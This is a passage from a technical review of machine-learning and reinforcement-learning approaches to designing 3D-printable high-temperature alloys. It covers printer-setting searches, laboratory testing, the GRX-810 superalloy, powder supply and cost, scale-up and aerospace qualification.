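If an alloy's composition is fixed, researchers can still search for printer settings that work. In *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys*, a study led from Washington State University, Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to print GRCop-42, a copper alloy with chromium and niobium that NASA developed for rocket engines. Copper reflects most infrared laser light and quickly carries away the heat it absorbs. Most users therefore print GRCop-42 with lasers of 2,000 watts or more, but the team had only a 1,000-watt laser.

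The researchers could vary five settings: the powder feed, the gas flow, the scan speed, the layer height and the thickness of an Inconel 718 base. The increments they allowed give about 102 million combinations at each laser power. The team's printing specialists had already tried 37 combinations over several months, and all 37 had failed.

The program started from those failures. It estimated whether a new combination of settings would work from the five most similar ones the team had tried. It then chose experiments based on both their chance of success and whether they would provide information that made later experiments more likely to succeed. Its goal was to find any settings that worked, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for the best ones. The researchers allowed ten experiments at each of four laser powers. Six of the 40 succeeded, three at 600 watts and one each at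 500, 700 and 950 watts.

The specialists' record is a better baseline for the program than the one Fadhel and colleagues use, which is trying all 100 million combinations, because nobody would try them all. The specialists' 37 experiments all failed, and then six of the program's 40 succeeded. If all 77 experiments had been equally likely to succeed, the six successes would all have fallen among the last 40 only about 1.6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the program could learn from the 37 failures, which the specialists had started without. The specialists also helped the program by ruling out settings that made no physical sense.

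The researchers conclude that fast scanning and thin layers are the key, but their results only partly support this. Four of the six successful prints used speeds of 1,550 or 1,600 mm per minute, but the one at 500 watts used 250, and one of the fast prints had nearly the thickest layer allowed. The laser delivered 120 joules per millimeter of track in the slow 500-watt print and about 23 in the fast 600-watt ones. Settings that work can differ widely, so a search that stops at the first success may miss better ones.

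At the paper's prices, each experiment costs $1,000 to $1,500 for the run and the analysis, so the 40 experiments for one alloy cost $40,000 to $60,000. Zhuang and Rielli could not afford such a search for every candidate, and an alloy that failed at one standard setting might have printed well at another.

### Choosing the alloy and the settings together

Sheikh and colleagues argue that designers should search compositions and settings at the same time. This is difficult because the 470 million five-metal compositions, each with 102 million possible settings, make nearly 50 quadrillion combinations.

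Fabbaloo's *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys* (2026), a trade-press account of a paper in *Nature Communications*, describes how a group led by Northeastern University in China used a model called UQ-KGAT to design more printable alloys. The researchers gave the model a map of known relationships, such as which variables affect how an alloy freezes, so that it didn't have to learn them from a small set of data. The model also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. A genetic algorithm then searched for combinations of alloy and laser settings with few predicted defects, avoiding those where the predictions were too uncertain.

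For nickel alloys, the team had 142 samples made by directed energy deposition. The search produced a new superalloy, which the team printed at about 1,500 watts and 10 mm per second. Defects covered 0.037% to 0.133% of the cross-sections. The alloy had a tensile strength of 1,307 MPa and stretched by 22.2% at room temperature, compared with 655 MPa and 7.5% at 900 °C. The team did the same for aluminum in a powder bed, using 163 samples from published papers, and printed an alloy with as little as 0.03% defects.

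These measurements were made on printed metal, which puts the work ahead of most studies of this kind. Fabbaloo suggests that the method might carry over to other alloys. The successes with nickel and aluminum, in different printers, give that some support. But neither metal turns brittle each time it cools, so neither search had to deal with the main reason tungsten cracks. A refractory version would need to include the relationship between cooling and brittleness in its map, along with samples that capture it.

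Collecting enough samples may be feasible, because the 142 nickel samples came from only five alloys, about 28 for each. The model therefore had plenty of data on settings but very little on composition, and must have relied heavily on the metallurgy built into it. Zhuang and Rielli could likewise print a few refractory alloys at many settings before using the agent to propose new ones. Recording the cracked samples would also be useful, since the search for copper settings began with only failures.

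## Making and testing the alloys, and returning the results

Once the agent has produced a ranked list, Zhuang and Rielli plan for UNSW to make and test the alloys in the laboratory, where an answer takes days or months instead of a thousandth of a second. They have not said how many alloys they will make in each round or which tests each alloy will get, but laboratories usually run the quick, cheap tests first so that only a few alloys reach the slow ones.

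### Choosing a batch

The alloys at the top of the agent's list make a poor batch because similar alloys get similar predictions. The first four might all be niobium alloys that differ by 1% tungsten. If the surrogate's prediction is too high for one of them, it is probably too high for all four, so making and testing all four would teach the laboratory little more than testing one.

In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Compositional Design of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this with K-means clustering. The program places K centers among the candidates, assigns each candidate to its nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Adding groups always fits the candidates more tightly, but beyond four the improvement was small. The team therefore made four alloys in each round, one from the center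 of each group.

It would also help to include one familiar alloy, such as C-103, in every batch. If its strength drops from one batch to the next, the powder or the printer has probably changed, and the new alloys' results from that batch are also suspect.

### Checking what came out of the machine

The times in this table are rough figures for one small sample, assuming that the equipment is free.

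| Step | What it shows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Whether the alloy survives the build | Hours |
| X-ray analysis in an electron microscope | The actual composition | Hours |
| Weighing in water, polished sections | Pores and cracks | A day |
| X-ray diffraction | The types of crystal | Hours |
| High-resolution electron microscopy | Fine particles, dislocations and boundaries | Days |
| Atom probe | Where each element has gathered | Days to weeks |
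| Hardness | A rough guide to strength | Minutes |
| Hot compression or tension | Yield strength and ductility | A day, with machining |
| Oxidation | Damage from hot air | A day to two weeks |
| Creep | Slow stretching under load | Days to months |

Most laboratories that screen refractory alloys make them by melting small pieces of metal together with an electric arc, which takes minutes, rather than by printing. Wen's team remelted each ingot at least five times to mix the elements. Arc melting can rule out weak compositions quickly, but it doesn't show whether an alloy will crack when printed.

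Ordering a custom alloy powder to print each candidate would be slow and expensive, so researchers often blend powders of the pure metals instead. The printed sample may therefore not match the recipe. Abdelmaqsoud and colleagues dropped one of their seven printed tungsten alloys from the analysis and described the other six by their measured compositions.

The laboratory measures a sample's composition with an electron microscope. The beam knocks electrons out of the atoms, which then give off X-rays with energies particular to each element. This method measures small amounts of oxygen poorly, so the laboratory needs a separate test, usually one that melts a piece of the sample and analyzes the gas it releases. The model has to learn from the measured composition. If the agent specified 10% tungsten and the sample contains 14%, recording the result under 10% gives the model false training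 data.

The next check is for empty space inside the metal. Smith, Kantzos and colleagues (2023), in *A 3D printable alloy designed for extreme environments*, weighed samples of NASA's GRX-810 in air and then in water, and calculated the density:

$$\rho = \frac{M_a}{M_a-M_w}\,(\rho_w-\rho_0)+\rho_0$$

Here $M_a$ and $M_w$ are the readings in air and in water, and $\rho_w$ and $\rho_0$ are the densities of water and air. A tungsten sample that weighs 20.0 grams in air and 18.8 grams in water has a density of about 16.6 g/cm³. Solid tungsten has a density of 19.25 g/cm³, so 14% of the sample's volume is empty.

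Water can seep into cracks that reach the surface, which makes the metal seem denser than it is. The NASA team therefore watched for bubbles and saw none. It also examined a polished cross-section under a microscope. The two methods gave 99.96% and 99.97% of full density.

### Looking inside the metal

X-ray diffraction identifies the crystal phases in a sample from the angles at which they scatter X-rays. Wen's team used it before and after squeezing its best alloys at 1,000 °C and found the same phases both times, so the structure had survived a short test at that temperature. Diffraction can miss a phase that makes up only a percent or two of the metal, and even that small amount can cause cracks if it lies along the boundaries between crystals.

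Electron microscopes show the finest detail when the beam passes through the sample, so researchers grind a disc thin and dissolve its center until electrons can get through. In GRX-810, Smith's team found that chromium, tungsten and rhenium had gathered at the crystal boundaries, along with small carbides. The team thinks both features helped keep the boundaries from separating during creep.

Atom probe microscopy, Rielli's specialty, covers a much smaller volume but can measure composition over a few nanometers. ORNL's *Strong Additively Manufactured High-Entropy Alloys* describes a printed alloy in which microscopy showed thin alternating layers of two crystal types. The atom probe confirmed that composition also varied on a nanometer scale within the body-centered cubic layers. Neutron diffraction during loading showed how the two crystal types shared the load.

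These methods mainly help explain results, so Rielli would not need them for every sample. They would be most useful for the best alloys and for any that failed even though the model predicted success.

### Strength, creep and oxidation

A hardness test is the quickest mechanical test. A machine presses a hard tip into the metal and measures the dent, and dividing the hardness by three gives a rough yield strength. But the surrounding metal squeezes the dented region from all sides and keeps cracks from opening, so a brittle alloy can still get an excellent result.

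In *Refractory high entropy alloy dataset with room temperature ductility screening*, Detor, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) at GE Research made 82 refractory alloys by arc melting and used a fast compression test to rank the ductility of each from 0 to 5. This ranking is too coarse for designing a part, but it could keep the most brittle alloys out of the expensive tests.

To measure hot strength, Wen's team heated cylinders 6 mm wide and 9 mm tall at 10 °C per second, held them at the test temperature for five minutes, and compressed them. The team repeated each measurement two or three times. At the loading rate it used, shortening a sample by 17% takes about three minutes, so the test measures how the alloy resists a brief load. A part that has to hold its shape for a year also needs a creep test.

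Creep tests can delay the whole loop. In one NASA test, a printed GRX-810 bar took 2,804 hours (117 days) to stretch by 1%. If Zhuang and Rielli waited that long in each round, six rounds would take almost two years.

Engineers shorten creep tests by raising the temperature or the load. A common rule of thumb, the Larson-Miller parameter, assumes that this quantity stays constant for a given alloy, load and amount of creep:

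$$P = T\,(20+\log_{10} t)$$

$T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $t$ the time in hours. By this rule, the 2,804-hour result at 1,093 °C corresponds to about 56 hours at 1,200 °C. The rule fails if the hotter metal deforms differently.

Testing under a heavier load can also mislead. In *The mechanisms underlying the enhanced high-temperature properties of GRX-810*, Smith, Kantzos and colleagues (2025) compared samples with average crystal sizes of about 34 and 45 micrometers. At 1,093 °C and 41 MPa, the coarser metal lasted 1,800 hours and the finer metal lasted 180. At 62 MPa, both failed after about 10 hours. A laboratory that tested only at the higher load would finish within a day but wrongly conclude that crystal size doesn't affect how long the alloy lasts.

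Zhuang and Rielli could get around the delay by ranking each batch on quick tests and starting long creep tests on one or two of the best alloys. The creep results would arrive a few rounds late but could still help correct the model.

Oxidation tests can run alongside the others. In the 2023 study, Smith's team heated small polished plates in an air-filled furnace for 100 hours in total, taking them out to weigh them every hour at first and then at longer intervals. Cooling the plates is part of the test, because metal and oxide shrink by different amounts, which can make the oxide flake off. Both GRX-810 and Inconel 718 gained weight for a few hours as oxide grew, but by the seventh hour both were losing weight as it flaked away, so a single weighing in between could have shown almost no change.

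A sample's history also affects the result. At 1,200 °C, Inconel 718 disintegrated after three one-hour cycles in the 2023 study but lasted 80 hours in the 2025 one. The 2023 sample had already spent 100 hours at 1,093 °C, which probably explains much of the difference. A database that listed only the alloy and the temperature would contain two contradictory entries.

### Updating the prediction

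Suppose the surrogate predicted a yield strength of 900 MPa at 1,000 °C, with an uncertainty of 150 MPa, and the laboratory measures 700 MPa, give or take 50. The model should not simply replace one number with the other, because both contain some information. If both errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_p/\sigma_p^2+\mu_m/\sigma_m^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+1/\sigma_m^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}$$

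The subscript $p$ marks the prediction and $m$ the measurement. The measurement is three times as precise, so it gets nine times the weight:

$$\mu = \frac{900\times 1+700\times 9}{10}=720\ \text{MPa}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{150}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 47\ \text{MPa}$$

The larger benefit is better predictions for alloys that nobody has made. A Gaussian process treats its errors on similar compositions as related, so one test can move many similar alloys down the list. Suppose it had predicted 950 ± 150 MPa for an alloy similar to the tested one, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors. The disappointing measurement lowers that prediction to about 806 MPa and reduces its uncertainty to 98 MPa. If the correlation were only 0.1, the prediction would fall to 932 MPa and the uncertainty would hardly change.

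All of this depends on realistic uncertainties. If the model's prediction had an uncertainty of only 30 MPa, the combined estimate would be 847 MPa, far above the laboratory's measurement. When a prediction misses by this much, the researchers should widen the model's uncertainties rather than accept the combined estimate.

The 50 MPa can also be misleading. Testing four samples instead of one halves the random error, but if all four came from the same bad batch of powder, averaging their results won't remove the effect of the flaw they share.

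After the update, the agent's Q values still reflect the old predictions, so it needs more training too, as in Xian's closed loop for phase-change alloys.

### Why failures belong in the database

Zhuang and Rielli describe discarding virtual candidates that score badly, which is harmless. But discarding the record of a printed sample that cracked would bias the model, because the alloys that survive are not typical of those the laboratory tried.

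A lab might make ten prints of tungsten-rich alloys, of which seven crack and the other three have an average strength of 800 MPa. It might also make ten prints of alloys with less tungsten, of which one cracks and the other nine average 650 MPa. If the database contains only the samples that could be tested, the tungsten-rich alloys look better, and the agent will propose more of them. Including the failures shows that tungsten-rich prints have a 30% chance of success, compared with 90% for the others.

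The database needs a separate entry for whether each print succeeded, and a separate model to predict it, as in the search by Mulukutla and colleagues. Entering a strength of zero for a cracked sample would be wrong, since the metal between the cracks may be very strong. The database should also record the laser settings, the oxygen level and the kind of crack. Otherwise the model might attribute a failure to the composition when a bad setting caused it.

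Researchers seldom publish results for alloys that failed, so Rielli's own failed prints could be some of the most valuable data in the project.

### Twenty-four refractory alloys in six rounds

Wen and colleagues have come closest so far to running Zhuang and Rielli's loop for refractory metals, though without a printer or a reinforcement learning agent. They wanted an alloy that was strong at 1,000 °C and could deform at room temperature. They started with hot-strength data for 54 alloys and ductility data for 145, all arc-melted. Their search space contained about 2 billion compositions, each with four to six elements from a list of ten, at 5 to 35% per element.

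Two surrogate models predicted the properties from composition alone. A genetic algorithm then searched for the best compromises between the two expected improvements. The team made and tested four alloys per round, added the results to the data, and refitted the surrogates.

The best-known result is Zr13Nb27Mo26Hf13Ta21. It had a yield strength of 1,061 MPa at 1,000 °C and about 940 MPa at 1,200 °C, and at room temperature it shortened by 17.2% before breaking. The old Air Force alloy of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten had a yield strength of 506 MPa at 1,200 °C, and at room temperature it shortened by less than 3% before breaking. The new alloy is also lighter, with a density of 11.0 g/cm³ by the density formula. Its specific strength at 1,200 °C is therefore about 85 MPa per g/cm³, compared with 37 for the older alloy.

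Another alloy from the search was less strong but more ductile. It had a yield strength of 714 MPa at 1,000 °C and shortened by at least 50% at room temperature without breaking. The equal mix of hafnium, niobium, tantalum, titanium and zirconium is about as ductile but has a yield strength of only 295 MPa at 1,000 °C.

Half of the 24 alloys beat at least one of the best earlier compromises on both properties. The four best all came from the last two rounds, as expected if the models were learning. But the researchers also steered the search. After five rounds, they noticed that the good alloys often contained zirconium, niobium, molybdenum, hafnium and tantalum, so they restricted the sixth round to those five metals. This cut the list from 2 billion compositions to 553,401, and the 940 MPa alloy came from that round.

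The 940 MPa was also a bonus, because the surrogates predicted strength at 1,000 °C. The training data already included an alloy with a higher yield strength at that temperature, 1,207 MPa, but it broke at 4.3% strain. The search found a better balance of strength and ductility, but not a stronger alloy.

Wen's team reports no tensile, creep or oxidation tests on these alloys, and acknowledges that refractory high-entropy alloys are far less resistant to oxidation than superalloys. The team also made no comparison batch of alloys chosen at random or by a metallurgist, so the study can't show how many rounds the method saved.

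Other loops, such as the oxidation search by Bejjipurapu and colleagues, have had related goals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Active learning design of bcc solid solution alloys with gigapascal strength*, sought alloys as ductile as pure metals.

### Toronto's printed nickel-cobalt-chromium alloys

A group at the University of Toronto made 3D printing part of the loop. According to Gaulin, in *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat*, the system started with data on 27 alloys and 21 descriptors. It then ran six rounds of active learning, in which a model picks the next samples partly for the information they will provide. Some rounds favored alloys that were likely to print well, and others favored riskier alloys that might be harder.

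The team had already tried 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed to find settings that gave dense metal. When one candidate developed hot cracks, the researchers added the failure to the data, and the model moved its search to a part of the range where alloys print well.

The work took a few weeks, according to U of T Engineering, and produced six printable alloys about 40% harder at room temperature than an equal mix of the three metals. At 600 °C, an alloy of 12% nickel, 62% cobalt and 26% chromium was 46.2% harder than the equal mix. The same alloy was only 4.4% harder than Inconel 625, the commercial superalloy the university chose for comparison, and repeated hardness tests on the same metal can easily differ by that much.

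The oxidation result is more impressive. An alloy of 36% nickel, 14% cobalt and 50% chromium gained 84.6% less weight than Inconel 625 at 1,000 °C. The group hopes to reach 1,200 °C, which will be harder for an alloy that depends on chromium for protection. Smith and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper on GRX-810 that chromium oxide becomes unstable at 1,100 °C.

The search was also small, because three metals in steps of 1% make only 5,151 compositions. Talbot and Zou (2025) point out in *Design of New NiCoCr Alloys for Additive Manufacturing through High-Throughput Experiments* that most earlier studies looked at equal mixes or at alloys with one dominant element, so some of these compositions were unexplored. The study did not measure ductility or fatigue (damage from repeated loading). It shows that a loop can learn from cracked prints, which is what Zhuang and Rielli most need, but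 in a much easier family of metals, none of which turns brittle as tungsten does.

### USC's 500 alloys in one print

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and three other universities instead printed nearly everything. Bathurst (2026), in *No Time for Trial and Error*, describes how their laser printer mixed tungsten, rhenium and osmium powders and kept changing the feed rates as it worked. One run produced nearly 500 compositions in a few hours. Wen Chen, one of the leaders of the work, says that making, testing and analyzing a single alloy the usual way can take several days.

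Lookman and colleagues trace this kind of experiment to the late 1990s, when automated machines deposited thin films whose composition varied from one side to the other. Those methods could make only films, while 3D printing can make small volumes of solid metal, which are more like a real part.

An automatic indenter then mapped hardness at temperatures up to 1,400 °C. The best composition, W42Re30Os28, had a yield strength of about 1.8 GPa at room temperature and 1.4 GPa at 1,400 °C, so it kept 78% of its strength. The Air Force alloy had a yield strength of 421 MPa at 1,400 °C, although that was measured by compressing a whole cylinder.

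The new alloy would be hard to use. Its calculated density is 20.6 g/cm³, more than twice that of a superalloy. Chen argues that a stronger metal allows thinner parts, which is true where strength determines the thickness. Rhenium and osmium are also among the rarest metals, and osmium reacts with air to form a volatile, highly toxic oxide. The team next aims to find alloys that withstand high tensile loads as well as compression, so this alloy's behavior in tension is still an open question.

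The researchers covered nearly the whole range of the three metals without using a model to choose the alloys, and they plan to add predictive models later. With three metals, 500 samples are enough for steps of about 3% in composition. Five metals at that spacing would need roughly 46,000 samples, or more than 90 print runs. An agent or a Bayesian search could help there by choosing which region the printer should cover next. A gradient print would also help with Zhuang and Rielli's shortage of data, because one run can show where cracking starts as tungsten increases.

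### What GRX-810 is evidence for

Zhuang and Rielli's example of success is GRX-810, which NASA developed. They describe it as a printed alloy, designed with computational methods, that is 1,000 times more durable at high temperatures than traditional alloys. The durability claim is based on a solid measurement, but one much narrower than their wording suggests.

By weight, GRX-810 is about 32% nickel, 32% cobalt and 30% chromium, with 3% tungsten, 1.5% rhenium, 0.8% niobium and traces of titanium, aluminum and carbon. It also contains tiny particles of yttrium oxide. In ASM International's *NASA's New Superalloy for Extreme Environments* (2023), the alloy's inventors say that they added some refractory elements to improve performance, but tungsten, rhenium and niobium together make up only 2% of the atoms. The alloy starts to melt below about 1,370 °C, since the 2025 paper's highest test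 temperature, 1,316 °C, was above 97% of the temperature at which melting begins. GRX-810 is therefore closer to a superalloy and is not a refractory alloy.

Reinforcement learning played no part in its design. Smith's team started from equal amounts of nickel, cobalt and chromium and used thermodynamic software to calculate the effect of adding other elements. It set limits in advance:

- the metal should keep a single face-centered cubic crystal structure, with no unwanted phases above 810 °C
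- carbides should form at the crystal boundaries and remain stable above 1,200 °C
- the alloy should freeze over a range of less than 100 °C, to make it printable

Within those limits, the team searched for the composition whose dissolved elements would strengthen the metal most. NASA says the search took 30 simulations, while the 2023 paper reports more than 10 million equilibrium calculations. Both figures can be correct if each simulation covered many compositions and temperatures.

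The software search left out yttrium oxide because the thermodynamic database did not describe it well. The researchers added it by shaking the metal and oxide powders together until the fine oxide particles stuck to the metal powder. Printing was essential to the result because the laser then spread the oxide through the metal. The researchers had developed this technique on an earlier nickel-cobalt-chromium alloy, so GRX-810 came from years of laboratory experience as well as a computer search.

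The factor of 1,000 is a ratio of creep times at 1,093 °C. Smith's team compared how long each alloy took to stretch by 1% under a load of 20 MPa, taking the figure for C-103 from earlier work:

| Alloy | Time to 1% creep (hours) | GRX-810's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Inconel 718, printed | 2.2 | 1,275 times |
| Haynes 230, wrought | 5 | 561 times |
| C-103, wrought, in vacuum | 1,170 | 2.4 times |
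| GRX-810, as printed | 2,804 | |

The largest ratio comes from comparing GRX-810 with Inconel 718 at a temperature far above Inconel 718's usual limit. The comparison is fair in one sense, because manufacturers print Inconel 718 and have few printable alternatives. Against C-103, the only refractory alloy in the group, the advantage falls to 2.4 times, although GRX-810 achieved this in air while C-103 needed a vacuum.

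The particles alone don't explain the result. An earlier version, with yttrium oxide but only small additions of rhenium and boron, reached 1% creep in about 9 hours, although its particles looked much the same in the microscopy done at the time. The 2025 study examined GRX-810 more closely and found finer, more numerous oxide particles, with a different crystal structure from those usually seen in such alloys. The researchers attribute the alloy's high-temperature strength to these particles and think its other elements may help form them. A search based on composition could not have predicted this, because nobody had yet seen these particles.

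A load of 20 MPa is also light. Steiner (2026), in *Tim Smith on GRX-810*, mentions creep lifetimes of over 6,000 hours, but in the 2025 tests the alloy lasted only about 10 hours at three times that load. It also crept faster when loaded across the build direction, and at 1,093 °C it stretched by 15% across the build direction, compared with 55% along it. The single-crystal superalloys used in turbine blades remain stronger than GRX-810 up to about 1,200 °C. NASA's example of a suitable part is a combustor's fuel-air mixer, which gets very hot but does not spin.

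GRX-810 supports Zhuang and Rielli's argument that engineers should design alloys for the printer instead of adapting old ones. But its rule for printability, a narrow freezing range, would not be enough for refractory alloys.

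## From a small sample to a flying part

An alloy that prints without cracks and passes laboratory tests still exists only as a few small samples. Zhuang and Rielli warn that a thumbnail-sized sample may behave very differently from a large, complex part, and that printable refractory powders are expensive and hard to find. An aircraft maker would also have to protect the part from oxidation and show that every copy will be as good as the first.

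### Buying the powder

A powder-bed printer needs round, solid grains that spread evenly, typically 15 to 45 micrometers across. Mireles (2021), in *Additive Manufacture of Refractory Metals for Aerospace Applications*, a NASA presentation, reports that few companies sell refractory powder, and that the grains are usually jagged and made of a single metal. Manufacturers usually make round powder by breaking up a stream of molten metal with gas jets, but this is difficult with refractory metals because their melting points are so high. They can instead pass jagged grains through a hot plasma, which melts them into balls. In 2021, Mireles listed only a few refractory alloys available as printing powder, including C-103 and some mixtures of tantalum and tungsten.

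A composition that an agent has just proposed will not be on such a list. Thermo-Calc Solutions used computer models to design Tanbium, a tantalum-niobium alloy for rocket engines, but another company, Metalysis, has to make the powder. According to Industrial News' *Metalysis to develop new rocket alloy for Skyrora under ESA programme*, Metalysis will use electrolysis on solid material, which avoids melting very different metals together. NASA's *GRC103y* describes an easier route, in which NASA engineers strengthened the established alloy C-103 by coating its powder with yttrium oxide, as in GRX-810.

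The metals' prices can also change quickly. China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 metric tons of tungsten in 2025, according to *TUNGSTEN*, a US Geological Survey summary (Saloum, 2026). China introduced new export controls that February, and over the year the price of tungsten concentrate in Rotterdam rose from about $34 to $69 per kilogram of tungsten. Industrial Info, citing the International Energy Agency, reports a 620% rise between January 2025 and April 2026. A scoring program that used tungsten prices from early 2025 would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of tungsten alloys.

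Niobium is cheaper, at about $26 per kilogram in the form that steelmakers use. But Brazil produces about 93% of it, and the United States imports all its niobium (Friedline, *NIOBIUM (COLUMBIUM)*, 2026). Tantalum ore cost $180 per kilogram of tantalum oxide in November 2025 (USGS, *TANTALUM*, 2026), or about $220 per kilogram of tantalum. Printing parts locally can shorten the distance they travel to the user, but the metal still comes from the same few countries.

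### How much metal printing saves

Engineers measure waste with the buy-to-fly ratio, which is the mass of metal bought divided by the mass of the finished part:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{bought}}}{m_{\text{part}}}, \qquad \text{share wasted} = 1-\frac{1}{R}$$

A 1 kg part cut from a 20 kg bar has a ratio of 20 and wastes 95% of the metal. Zhuang and Rielli's figure for machining therefore agrees with *Additive Manufacture of Refractory Alloy C103 for Propulsion Applications* (Mireles, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020), which reports that machining can remove 95 to 98% of a bar of C-103. That range is for thrusters and nozzles, which have thin walls around a large empty space, so machining a solid bracket would waste much less.

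For printing, Mireles and colleagues put the waste at 5 to 10% of the printed part's mass and the ratio at about 1.1. This counts oversized powder, supports (temporary struts that hold up overhangs) and metal that a machinist removes at the end. It does not count failed builds. The following example, with invented figures, includes them:

| Item | Metal (kg) |
|---|---|
| Finished part | 1.00 |
| Supports | 0.10 |
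| Extra metal for final machining | 0.15 |
| Powder too coarse or contaminated to use | 0.15 |
| Total for one build | 1.40 |
| Average per good part if one build in five fails | 1.75 |

The ratio is now 1.75, so 43% of the metal is wasted. Machining the same part from a 20 kg bar would take more than 11 times as much metal. About 13 of every 14 builds would have to fail for printing to use that much. A failure rate that high is possible while a laboratory is looking for settings that work, as in the copper-alloy search that began with 37 failures, but it is very unlikely in regular production.

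The savings also depend on reusing powder. A build 10 cm tall in a chamber 25 cm square takes about 33 kg of C-103 powder, if the grains fill 60% of the space, even for a 1 kg part. If none of the leftover powder were reusable, printing would waste more than machining. Mireles and colleagues say users can recycle most of it by gradually mixing in fresh powder, but the powder can pick up oxygen with each use. Their powder started with 441 parts per million of oxygen, and the printed, heat-treated metal contained 1,070, some of it in a removable surface layer. They mention ways to clean old powder with hydrogen but did not test them.

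Using less metal saves less money than the ratios suggest, because powder costs more than bar. Mireles and colleagues found powder about a third more expensive in 2020, while Nahin's team gives C-103 prices at which powder is five times as expensive as the ordinary alloy. At $500 per kilogram, the 20 kg bar costs $10,000. The 1.75 kg of powder would cost about $1,200 at the first markup and $4,400 at the second. The material for printing is still cheaper, but these figures leave out machine time, heat treatment and inspection.

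### Why a large part differs from a sample

Heat takes much longer to leave a large part. The time it needs to travel a distance $L$ through a metal is roughly:

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{\alpha}$$

The diffusivity $\alpha$ measures how quickly temperature differences even out and is about 35 mm² per second for hot tungsten. Heat takes about 3 seconds to travel through a 1 cm sample to the build plate, but nearly 5 minutes through 10 cm. If the printer adds a layer every 30 seconds, the sample has time to cool between layers, while the tall part gets hotter as the build continues. The extra heat may keep tungsten from becoming brittle during the build, but it also gives the crystals more time to grow, so the top and bottom of the part can end up with different strengths.

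*Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes such differences within printed parts. Properties can also vary with a part's position in the chamber and from one build to the next. Manufacturers often print small test bars beside a part, but the report calls these "of limited value" because they may not have the same structure as the part.

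A larger part also has more places for a crack to start. If each cubic centimeter has an independent 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, a 1 cm³ sample will probably be sound, but a 500 cm³ part has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one.

Some faults appear only when a part is used as intended. Mireles's 2021 presentation describes printed tungsten pieces with walls 0.5 to 1 mm thick, such as a thruster might need. All leaked nitrogen at low pressure through tiny cracks. Hot isostatic pressing, which squeezes hot metal with high-pressure gas to close its pores, made no difference, perhaps because the gas could enter cracks that reached the surface. Even in the best condition tested, the printed tungsten had about half the tensile strength of conventionally made tungsten.

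Large refractory parts are also hard to inspect. Manufacturers rely on X-ray scans to find flaws inside printed parts, but dense metals absorb and scatter too much of the beam. At 400 kiloelectronvolts, about 16% of the beam gets straight through 5 mm of tungsten, but only 0.06% gets through 2 cm. Neutrons penetrate better, but few companies offer neutron scans, and the scans can make a part radioactive. Ultrasound works poorly on the rough surface of a printed part.

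Directed energy deposition can make parts too large for a powder bed. NASA used it for a large rocket nozzle and cut production time from years to months or weeks, according to NASA's *Rapid Analysis and Manufacturing Propulsion Technology (RAMPT)*. But metal cools more slowly in this process than in a powder bed, so tests on powder-bed samples would not establish the strength of a part made this way.

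### Coating the part

For parts used in oxygen, Mireles recommends coatings such as molybdenum silicide or R512E, a mixture of silicon with 20% iron and 20% chromium by weight. Technicians usually apply R512E as a slurry and heat the part in a vacuum so that the silicon reacts with the metal. In hot air, the coating grows a glassy layer that slows the movement of oxygen into the metal.

Printing makes parts more difficult to coat. Mireles and colleagues' C-103 samples had an average surface roughness of 8 to 13 micrometers, and the researchers say that how well coatings stick to these surfaces still needs to be tested. Chemical etching or blasting with small beads can smooth the outside of a part, but narrow internal channels, one of the main reasons to print a part, are difficult to smooth, coat or inspect.

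A new alloy may also need a new coating. If the metal shrinks by one part per million more than its coating for each kelvin of cooling, a 1,000 K drop strains the coating by 0.1%, which can be enough to crack a brittle layer. A designer who plans to coat the part could give the bare metal's oxidation resistance less weight in the agent's reward. But the program would need to predict how compatible the alloy and coating are, and the bare metal would still have to survive for a while if the coating chipped.

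### Qualification

Qualification is the work a company does to show that a material, process or part meets its requirements, and certification is a regulator's formal approval. Aerospace engineers have reason to be cautious with new ways of making metal. According to The Aerospace Corporation, a turbine disk made from metal powder burst in an F/A-18 fighter during a flight in 1980.

Much of the work goes into finding strengths that designers can rely on. An average is not enough, because half of all parts could be weaker. For critical parts, engineers commonly look for a strength that they are 95% confident at least 99% of the material will exceed. If they assume nothing about how the results are spread, they need at least 299 samples:

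$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 299$$

The lowest result then serves as the design strength. Measuring a single property this way at five temperatures and in two directions would take 2,990 tests. Engineers can run fewer tests if the results follow a known curve, but they must also test metal from several batches.

This rule favors consistent alloys. Suppose one alloy has an average strength of 700 MPa with a standard deviation of 50, and another has an average of 650 MPa with a standard deviation of 20. If the results follow a bell curve, 99% of samples exceed about 584 MPa for the first alloy and 603 MPa for the second, so designers could rely on more strength from the second. An agent rewarded for average strength would wrongly choose the first.

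Glaessgen and colleagues estimate that a full set of design strengths for one material and process costs over $1 million and takes over 18 months. NIST's *Qualification for Additive Manufacturing Materials, Processes, and Parts*, first published in 2014 by the US standards agency, says that full qualification by testing often takes thousands of tests, millions of dollars and 5 to 15 years. Bihlman, a consultant who volunteers for the standards organization SAE, estimates that developing a new aerospace alloy costs $2 million to $10 million and takes up to 10 years. These estimates cover different amounts of work, but even the smallest far exceeds the cost of printing and testing a few samples.

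NIST describes two shorter routes. A company can show that its material is equivalent to one that has already qualified, or it can rely mainly on a computer model and confirm the results with a few tests. The first route is little help with a truly new alloy. The second faces legal limits. Glaessgen and colleagues report that the FAA's material rules for airframes accept only test data. Some rules on fatigue and damage allow analysis backed by tests, and the standards of NASA and several US military agencies neither require nor rule out computer models of materials.

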